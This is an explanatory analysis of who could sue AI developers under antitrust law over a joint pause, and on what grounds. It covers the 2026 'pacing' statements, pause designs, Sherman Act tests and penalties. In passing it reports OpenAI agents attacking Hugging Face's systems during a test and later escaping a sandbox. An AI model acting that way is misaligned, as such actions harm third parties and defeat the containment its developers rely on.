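# Who can sue AI developers that jointly pause development, and for what

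## What a joint pause is and which laws it may break

A joint pause is an agreement among rival AI developers to stop or slow the training or release of models. People in the industry also call it a pacing agreement. The rivals are the companies that make the best-known chatbots: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, through its Google DeepMind laboratory (Gemini), and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, still often called xAI (Grok). They compete for the same subscribers and business customers. Under competition law (called antitrust law in the US), an agreement among competitors to supply less is among the most serious offences, and good intentions are usually no excuse. A customer or public authority may therefore see a pause as a cartel, even if the developers regard it as a precaution against catastrophe.

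Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity's survival, asked every lab to stop training runs for six months in an open letter that tens of thousands of people signed. The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that no lab paused, and he thinks this was plainly because none could be confident that the others would follow.

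### The events of June to September 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the market leader Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. The Institute wrote that if there were systems to verify what rivals were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The Institute thought that a developer stopping alone would only change who is in front.

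In July, employees of the frontier companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, they asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief scientists and co-founders of the labs. A copy of the list that akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. Although the signatories addressed their request to a government, they also wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Subscribers who have since sued the companies date the alleged agreement from this statement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

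On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote it because AI was speeding up the development of AI and because, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
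2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The antitrust problem arises in step two of Amodei's plan. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the companies might agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain capability, such as breaking into software unaided, must pass specified safety tests before its developer may take it further or release it. They might also restrict the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan includes a complete pause only as the highest of the four levels of cooperation with China under step three, according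 to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The distinction between halting and slowing may help him less in antitrust law than one would expect, since lawyers also count an agreement to limit the pace of production as a restriction of output.

He called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that the request has met resistance in Washington.

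Three rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details still had to be worked out, and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports all three replies. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back the release of new capabilities, a distinction that matters in defining the alleged restraint. Altman saw no need to wait for an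 antitrust exemption before starting work, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The four companies publicly agreed on little. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit evaluators, which does not by itself reduce either company's output. The public replies contain no date, capability threshold or cap on computing power that any two companies accepted. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* treats neither Altman's reply nor Musk's as a full endorsement of the plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), wrote that the others "endorsed variations within hours", which is roughly accurate. They may have agreed to more in private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and were working on a standards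 body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three needed no waiver for it.

On 18 September four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Amodei has since moved further from talk of a pause. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (dated November 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and asks for legislation.

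### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk of a pause depends a good deal on its design. The most developed design is the evaluation-based coordination scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead considers how an antitrust court would view each part of the scheme.

Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. The other developers are notified and stop work on their own similar models. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and the developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. Notifying the other developers is the delicate part under antitrust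 law, because a company that has failed no test then delays its own product in response to a competitor's failure.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. In one, voluntary pausing, labs face public pressure to stop but have not promised to, and no law compels them. The antitrust risk is small because a company that truly decides for itself has not agreed with anyone, and without an agreement there is no case under the main US antitrust statute.

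In the version called a pausing agreement, the labs sign a contract with one another. Each agrees to have a third party test its models, to tell the other signatories when a model fails, and to pause until the model meets the thresholds. Felstead sees a considerable risk here because the parties would be promising one another to curtail research, development and supply.

In the intermediate version, which uses a mutual auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and none with its rivals. Each lab promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. Felstead finds this more defensible, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, but he points out that one firm's failure would still suppress another firm's output.

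Finally, a legislature or regulator could impose pausing requirements. The antitrust problem then largely disappears: companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

The legal risk rises with each promise the labs make to one another. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause effective, but would also prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A lab's lawyers will therefore want to leave out terms that its safety staff want included.

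In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise to stop competing, taken alone, could be seen as one company's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's assistance, which would create an understanding between two parties.

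Step one of Amodei's plan, as Anthropic has carried it out, is voluntary and restricts no output. It would come close to the mutual auditor if the same evaluators worked in every lab and a bad finding at one lab obliged the others to stop. Step two could be a pausing agreement or, if governments wrote the limits into law, a pausing requirement. The essay leaves both possibilities open.

### Section 1 and its two tests

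The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Almost any commercial contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read Section 1 to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Courts use one of two main tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements among rivals without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The standard examples are price fixing, dividing markets and restricting output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits in this way "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), a price-fixing case, a federal appeals court held that even considering the claimed benefits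 would have been a legal error.

Courts judge most agreements under the fuller test, the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the version the Supreme Court used in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the challenger first proves a substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendants then offer a justification that concerns competition, and the challenger can then respond that less restrictive means could have achieved the same benefit. An abbreviated version, the "quick look", falls between the two tests and applies to arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics.

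It is unsettled which test would apply to a joint pause. In form it is an agreement among competitors to develop and release less, or later, which points to the per se rule. Under *NCAA*, however, courts may decline to apply that rule if judges have no experience with the type of arrangement, or if the industry needs some restraints among competitors to have a product at all. (Sports teams, for example, must agree on rules to have matches to sell.) The first ground seems to fit an evaluation-triggered pause fairly well. The second fits poorly, because the labs have been selling models for years without any such agreement. Wording may matter too. Holland & Knight expect a court to view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

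Both claimants and labs have a stake in whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applies. Under the per se rule, a claimant has to prove the agreement and, if it is a private party, its own injury. Under the rule of reason, it must also define a market, show harm in that market, and rebut any justification the defendants offer, which usually takes several years and involves rival economists. A court applying the per se rule would not hear the labs' evidence about catastrophic risk.

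### Can safety justify a pause?

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the labs' best argument, that a pause is needed for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering, and that bad engineering "would be dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case. The argument that labs must pause jointly because competition makes AI dangerous sounds similar.

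The usual reply is that frontier AI is different in kind. Felstead cautiously suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause more charitably because the risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people outside any transaction. This argument has some force. The Court's faith in competition in *Professional Engineers* rests on buyers being able to look after themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relied on the same idea when he answered calls for a slowdown by saying that consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That may be true of a product that endangers its user, but it is much less reassuring about a model that serves its user well and helps him attack a stranger. Still, the distinction is not clean, because an unsafe bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer, and the Court rejected the safety argument anyway. AI's risks may differ in scale, but no court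 has yet held that a difference of scale is enough.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, according to the French technology site Clubic. If he is right, the labs need no safety exception, because they could defend the pause on grounds that the rule of reason already accepts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a six-month pause reduces output by half a year's worth and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The pause then raises expected output if the disaster would have destroyed more than fifty years' output.

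The argument depends on that one percentage point, which the defendants would have to prove and which nobody yet knows how to measure. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsed bridge carries no traffic. We doubt a court would accept it as a defense of a bare agreement to stop.

Lawrence's second point, the doctrine of ancillary restraints, helps more. Under this doctrine, a restriction among rivals can be lawful if it is subordinate to, and reasonably necessary for, a legitimate joint project. Labs that ran a common testing programme could defend a delay in release as a by-product of the tests. This defence becomes weaker the more the delay is itself the purpose of the agreement.

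John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs made their agreement harder to defend by announcing a slowdown, when they could have announced joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly second in command of the antitrust division, warns of a different charge, manipulating quality, which rivals do when they agree not to improve their products. He has in mind an agreement to hold back safety measures, but an agreement to hold back better models would also fit.

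### Who can bring a case

A lab's general counsel could advise against a pause even without expecting to lose in court. Several parties can sue over the same agreement, and if one decides not to, the others still can. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents (a parens patriae suit) or enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most US antitrust cases.

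Private claimants must also show antitrust injury, which is harm caused by the loss of competition that makes the conduct unlawful, and antitrust standing, which is a close enough connection to the violation to be proper parties to sue. Customers seeking damages under federal law must generally be direct purchasers, who bought from a defendant and not through an intermediary. European authorities need not prove an agreement's effects if it is a restriction by object, meaning that it is harmful enough to competition by its nature.

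| Challenger | Law | What it must prove | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, criminal case | Section 1 | Beyond reasonable doubt, an agreement; in practice, one within the per se rule | Fines, and prison for individuals |
| Justice Department, civil case | Section 1 | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | A court order against the pause |
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | An unfair method of competition, which can be a mere invitation to collude that no rival accepted | An order to stop |
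| State attorneys general | Section 1; state antitrust laws | A violation and, for damages, loss to the state's residents | Treble damages (three times the proven loss) for residents; injunctions; penalties under some state laws |
| Subscribers | Section 1; state antitrust laws | A violation, antitrust injury and standing; for federal damages, a direct purchase | Treble damages; injunctions |
| Startups, business customers and suppliers | Section 1; state antitrust laws | A violation, antitrust injury and standing; for customers seeking federal damages, a direct purchase | Treble damages; injunctions |
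| European Commission | Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | An agreement or concerted practice that restricts competition by object or effect | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; an order to end the conduct |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 | An agreement or concerted practice that restricts competition by object or effect | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; an order to end the conduct |

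## First question: is there an agreement to sue over?

Section 1 covers only agreements. Developers that each decide independently to slow down have not made an agreement, even if they all do so in the same month. Anyone who sues under Section 1, whether the Justice Department or a single subscriber, must therefore first prove that at least two developers agreed with each other.

The four subscribers who sued in September accept this limit. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they object to companies that take a "shortcut" and "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that decides on its own to slow its progress for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for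 regulation. They have to show that the companies did something other than these two lawful things.

### Agreement and imitation

An agreement doesn't have to be signed or use particular words. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Felstead quotes a Justice Department manual that describes an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors. According to the manual, the agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors need not show that anyone acted on it. Two labs that agreed in September to hold back a model until March could therefore be liable in September, though a private claimant would still have to show harm.

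Most cartels have no written contract, so claimants ask a court to infer the agreement from how the firms behaved. This is difficult because firms in a market with few sellers often behave alike without agreeing on anything. If one of two petrol stations on a road raises its price, the other may follow because doing so is profitable. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful". In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore complained that every major distributor refused to give it new films. Each distributor had a business reason to prefer the downtown cinemas, and the jury found no conspiracy. The Court let the verdict stand because parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement.

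Labs could arrive at a pause in the same way. Suppose one announces a delay, a second feels less pressure to release and delays too, and a third sees both and does the same. Customers wait just as long as they would under a contract, but if nobody promised anything, there is no Section 1 claim. One reason for tolerating this is that a court could hardly order the second lab to ignore what the first one does.

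Firms can only follow what they can see, however. Labs can see each other's model releases, just as petrol stations can see each other's prices, but they can't see each other's training runs. The New Indian Express noted that, from outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. If several labs cut back training at the same time without announcing it, a judge might well ask how each knew what the others were doing.

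### What a complaint must contain

The leading case on complaints is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone subscribers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, and the chief executive of one had said publicly that moving in might be a good way to turn a quick dollar, but that this didn't make it right. The Supreme Court still held that the complaint failed. Claimants must allege facts that, if true, suggest an actual agreement, and parallel conduct that "could just as well be independent action" is not enough. The Court also allowed the trial judge to read the full press articles that the subscribers had quoted in part. In them, the same executive called the business of moving in unsustainable. The AI companies can likewise show the judge the full text of Amodei's essay and the replies, including their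 qualifications.

Claimants can demand the defendants' internal emails and messages and question their executives under oath only if their complaint passes this early test. If it fails, they may never learn whether they were right, because the case is about private conversations.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the California court where the subscribers filed, has applied *Twombly* strictly. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), merchants claimed that banks had conspired with Visa and Mastercard over card fees. The court upheld the dismissal because the merchants had not answered the basic questions "who, did what, to whom (or with whom), where, and when?" Showing that the banks charged the fees the card networks had set was not enough. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), the court ruled, over one judge's dissent, against guitar buyers who alleged that Fender, Gibson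 and other makers had agreed on rules about minimum advertised prices. The makers had similar rules and attended the same trade meetings, but they had adopted the rules over several years, and each had its own reason to please Guitar Center, a large retailer that wanted such rules.

Courts call the additional facts that turn parallel conduct into evidence of agreement "plus factors". Several could matter for a joint pause:

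- **Extreme action against self-interest.** Firms often give up some profit for reasons of their own. According to *Musical Instruments*, the sacrifice suggests an agreement if it would be so perilous without one that no reasonable firm would make it alone.
- **A sudden common change.** *Twombly* gives the example of rivals that make complex and unprecedented changes at the same time for no other discernible reason.
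- **Private contact.** Talks between rivals about the restricted subject, shortly before they all act, count for a good deal. Joint membership of a trade association counts for little.
- **Invitation and adherence.** One firm proposes a common plan and the others, knowing that it has gone to all of them, carry it out.
- **A sense of obligation.** Firms that report to one another, excuse their departures from a plan or punish defectors do not behave like independent companies.
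- **A common motive.** This is the weakest factor, because nearly every firm in a concentrated market would gain from less competition.

### The September statements as evidence

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers' lawyers built their complaint from the companies' public statements. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they accuse the companies of "publicly agreeing" to pace the frontier. An agreement made in public still counts as an agreement, although cartels usually meet in secret. But the companies can offer an innocent explanation for each public statement, since executives also write for legislators, employees and investors.

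Amodei's essay is fairly clearly an invitation, because he addressed every frontier company in the democratic world and proposed that they coordinate limits on the rate of progress. An invitation that nobody accepts cannot violate Section 1, though the FTC may challenge it under Section 5. Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" may be the most useful to a claimant. A claimant's lawyer would read it as a motive to coordinate, since a lab that slows down alone loses customers but can keep them if the other labs slow down too. The employees' July statement and the Anthropic Institute's June essay point to the same motive.

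The same essay also helps the defence, because Amodei asked in it for a waiver. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Someone who asks for permission has usually not yet acted, and a chief executive who believes that an agreement would be unlawful has a reason not to make it. The subscribers can argue, however, that the footnote proves he knew the plan was unlawful.

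CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the subscribers' claim that the three rivals "confirmed their agreement the same day". Whether they accepted the invitation depends largely on what "agree" means, since one can agree with an opinion or agree to do something. Altman agreed with the opinion that the industry needs to pace the frontier, and promised to do something about evaluators. That promise could be called an acceptance, because it matched Anthropic's own commitment and came within hours, but it concerned inspection and not delay. Musk's three words commit SpaceXAI to nothing in particular, and Hassabis left the details open.

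Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption looks worse for the companies, and the subscribers quote it. The Los Angeles Times printed the full sentence, in which he said that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He had just been discussing consistent safety requirements, so the natural reading is that he was promising safety work, not promising to delay training or releases.

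The complaint answers the *Kendall* questions "who" and "when" well, by naming four executives and a date, but its answer to "did what" is weak. A promise to go slower could be enough, even without a detailed timetable, but the public replies contain no such promise.

Courts reached different results in two earlier cases about executives who publicly favoured restraint. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel* (2016), a federal judge in Washington let passengers proceed against the four largest US airlines, whose executives had spoken publicly of "capacity discipline" while the airlines limited the number of seats. In *In re Dynamic Random Access Memory* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims, based partly on the companies' public remarks about supply, that Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had agreed to limit the supply of memory chips. Only the memory-chip decision binds the California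 court. The buyers in that case could also point to parallel cuts in supply growth, which is more than the AI subscribers had when they filed, six days after the essay.

The claimants' best fact is the talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to NDTV Profit, the talks had been under way for several weeks when Chris Lehane spoke of them on 15 September, so they began before the essay appeared. Taking this together with what Altman said about discussions inside OpenAI, a judge could see a company that discussed pacing internally while talking to its rivals, then endorsed a rival's call for pacing within hours of publication. The telephone subscribers who sued in *Twombly* had no comparable evidence.

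Lehane, however, described the talks as being about safety and compared them with cooperation among airlines. The labs also have a history of lawful contact. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Felstead notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong, has an arrangement for its members to share information. Neither Lehane's account nor Felstead's list of the Forum's members includes SpaceXAI. Claimants must connect each defendant to the agreement, and the public evidence connects SpaceXAI only through Musk's posts.

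The pauses mostly help the defence. Before the essay, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused training again in late September, according to Fortune, after agents had again escaped a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test them. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a 30 November post by Amodei reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). These delays came at different times, and each company gave its own reason. They look like separate responses to a shared shock, which is an innocent explanation under *Twombly*. Amodei himself supplied that explanation when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident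 had happened to it.

OpenAI's first pause also weakens the argument that no reasonable lab would slow down alone, because OpenAI did. A claimant would answer that two or six weeks is a small sacrifice, and that a lab might not accept a long halt alone. Anthropic's delay is harder for the defence to explain because it followed the essay and the talks. Whether Anthropic decided on it independently depends on what it told its rivals beforehand, which outsiders do not know.

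Based on the public statements alone, the claim that the four companies agreed to slow down looks weak, and the first ruling seems more likely to be a dismissal with permission to file an improved complaint. Evidence from the talks could change this. A single email in which one lab offers to move a training date if another does the same would be stronger evidence than all the posts of 12 September. Without such an email, claimants who get past the pleading stage could still lose before trial, because under *Monsanto* they need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

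### A shared evaluator

Rivals can form an agreement without speaking to one another if each accepts a plan that someone else has proposed to all of them. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas that showed its older films. Each letter named all eight recipients. No one proved that the distributors had discussed the request, but they went along with it, and none would have gained much by acting alone. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because it was enough that the distributors joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

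Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The cinema chain is the hub, its dealings with each distributor are the spokes, and the understanding among the distributors is the rim. Without a rim there are only separate contracts, which courts judge more leniently. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer persuaded toy makers to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs and relayed assurances between them that the others would do the same. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), Apple kept book publishers informed of which competitors had signed its e-book contracts. The appeals courts found a rim in both cases because each supplier had acted on the understanding that its rivals would act too.

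The mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme comes close to this pattern. A lab probably wouldn't promise the auditor to stop work when another lab's model fails unless it expected the others to promise the same. To show an agreement, a claimant would need little more than the contracts and proof that each lab knew what the others had signed. The auditor's independence might help the labs justify the agreement, but it would not mean that there was no agreement.

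Evaluators who work in several labs do not, by that alone, create an agreement among the labs. *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, supports this. A federal judge dismissed it in 2024, partly because the hotels had started using the software at different times and could reject its recommendations, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result a year later on a narrower point. An evaluator whose findings each lab may ignore therefore carries much less antitrust risk than one whose findings oblige the other labs to stop. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If Accenture checks Anthropic's promises and its findings bind only Anthropic, it does not connect rivals. The risk arises if Accenture passes one lab's training plans or release dates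 to another, because an agreement to exchange such information can violate Section 1 under the rule of reason, even without any promise to pause.

### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs each lose $1 billion if both pause. If only one pauses, it loses $5 billion and the other gains $3 billion, so neither will pause alone. A promise to pause isn't enough either, because a lab that secretly continues while its rival pauses gains $3 billion instead of losing $1 billion. To make the promise worth keeping, the penalty for cheating must exceed $4 billion if cheating is certain to be detected, or $8 billion if inspectors catch it half the time. A pause that relies on self-interest therefore needs good inspection, heavy penalties, or some of each.

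Those terms prove an agreement. No company acting alone would promise to pay its rivals billions of dollars if it continued its own research, though it may admit inspectors for its own reasons, as Anthropic has done. The inspectors' reports would also show when each lab stopped, and any complaint about a defector would show that the other labs believed it had a duty to stop.

Amodei called embedded evaluators, his voluntary first step, "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments", and a claimant could describe them as inspectors for a cartel that the companies were still forming. That description would be a stretch at present, because inspectors need full access to police a cartel well. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the labs do not yet give evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they want to protect their intellectual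 property.

### Asking the government for a pause

Competitors may jointly lobby for a law that restricts competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railways' only aim was to destroy their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to appeals to officials, and courts now call it the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Rival labs can therefore draft a bill together and lobby for a compulsory pause. The doctrine largely protects the employees' July appeal to the US government and the part of Amodei's September essay in which he called regulation that targets all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing".

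The doctrine protects the request, but a judge may still admit a protected statement as evidence of the purpose of other conduct. The doctrine does not cover a sham, in which companies use government procedures to harass a rival without caring about the outcome.

A private standards body is not a government, even if governments tend to adopt its standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a private association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many states routinely wrote that code into law, but the Supreme Court refused to protect the steel makers from antitrust liability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have the same problem if the standards body they are working on told its members when to stop training.

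Companies also may not restrain trade to obtain a law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city passed legislation raising their fees. Many people thought they deserved the raise, but the Supreme Court found that their boycott violated antitrust law because they had restrained trade to bring the legislation about. Labs that agreed to withhold new models until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position.

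The protection also ends if labs agree to pause while they wait for Congress, even if an official encourages them to. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that officials could not grant immunity by tacit approval. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the Accord is not a statute, so a lab that agreed with its rivals to go further and limit training could not defend itself by saying that the White House had approved of the general idea.

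## Prosecution or civil suit by the Justice Department

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and can prosecute a joint pause as a crime or challenge it in a civil suit. Both kinds of case are based on the same sentence of the Act, and Congress left the choice to the Department. Past cases suggest that the Division would bring a civil suit against a published pause, if it acted at all. But the criminal penalties are severe enough that a lab's lawyers have to consider them first.

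### How the Division chooses

Under its staff manual, the Division generally reserves criminal prosecution for agreements among competitors that fall under the per se rule, such as price fixing, bid rigging and the division of customers or territories. It handles most other violations in civil suits. According to the manual, even an apparent per se violation may be unsuitable for prosecution if the case law is unsettled, the issues are truly novel, earlier decisions by prosecutors may have caused confusion, or clear evidence shows that the people involved did not appreciate the consequences of their actions.

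Developers have a good argument that the first two exceptions cover a joint pause. No court has decided which test applies to one, and an agreement to stop training when a model fails a safety evaluation has no close precedent. But the manual is internal guidance, so defendants cannot enforce it in court, and the next head of the Division can rewrite it.

To convict, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it. The leading case on intent is *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), in which plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were quoting. The trial judge told the jurors that if the calls affected prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended this. The Supreme Court rejected that instruction and held that jurors must decide for themselves whether there was intent,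 although it can be enough that the defendants knew the probable effects of what they did.

This does little to help the labs, because a lab that signs a pause knows its customers will get new models later. In a per se case, prosecutors have to prove even less. *United States v. Brown* (1991) concerned two billboard companies that had agreed not to compete for each other's sites. The Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove an intent to agree, but not an intent to harm competition.

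Prosecutors could also bring a criminal case under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Nash v. United States* (1913). They avoid doing so because they would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the agreement's harm to competition outweighed its benefits. If the rule of reason applies to joint pauses, criminal charges are therefore very unlikely.

### Fines and prison

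The Sherman Act allows fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison for up to ten years. A general statute on criminal fines lets a judge go higher, to twice the gain anyone made from the offence or twice the loss it caused. Since *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), a jury must find the amount of that gain or loss beyond reasonable doubt. In the case of AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of LCD screens, the jury found that the company's price-fixing cartel had gained at least $500 million. The judge fined the company $500 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the fine because the gains of every cartel member counted toward the limit.

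Within these limits, judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory. A company's base fine is 20% of its sales of the goods or services that the violation affected. The US Sentencing Commission estimated that price fixers gain about 10% of the selling price on average, and doubled this because customers lose more than the cartel gains. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a lower and an upper number to get a range for the fine. Both numbers depend on how culpable the company was.

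Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab with 3,000 employees sells $4 billion of access to its models during a six-month pause that its chief executive negotiated. Twenty per cent of that is $800 million. The culpability score starts at five points. The chief executive's involvement adds four in a company of that size. If the lab cooperates and accepts responsibility, its score falls by two to seven, for which the multipliers are 1.4 and 2.8. The recommended fine is therefore between $1.12 billion and $2.24 billion. To impose even the lower figure, the judge would need a jury finding that the pause produced a gain or loss of at least $560 million.

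The weak point in this calculation is the $4 billion. In a price-fixing case, the affected sales are usually those of the product whose price the cartel fixed. A pause holds back a model that nobody can buy yet, so the model has no sales to count. Prosecutors would say that the pause affected every subscription, since subscribers kept paying for an old model that the lab would otherwise have replaced. The lab would answer that it would have sold most of those subscriptions anyway, at the same price. A judge might compromise by counting the extra sales that the new model would have brought, say $500 million, but the guideline refers to commerce that a company has done, and the lab never made these sales.

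| What the judge counts | Affected commerce | Base fine | Recommended fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales during the pause | $4 billion | $800 million | $1.12–2.24 billion |
| Extra sales the delayed model would have brought | $500 million | $100 million | $140–280 million |
| Sales of the delayed model during the pause | None | None on this measure | Depends on the lab's gain or a table of standard amounts |

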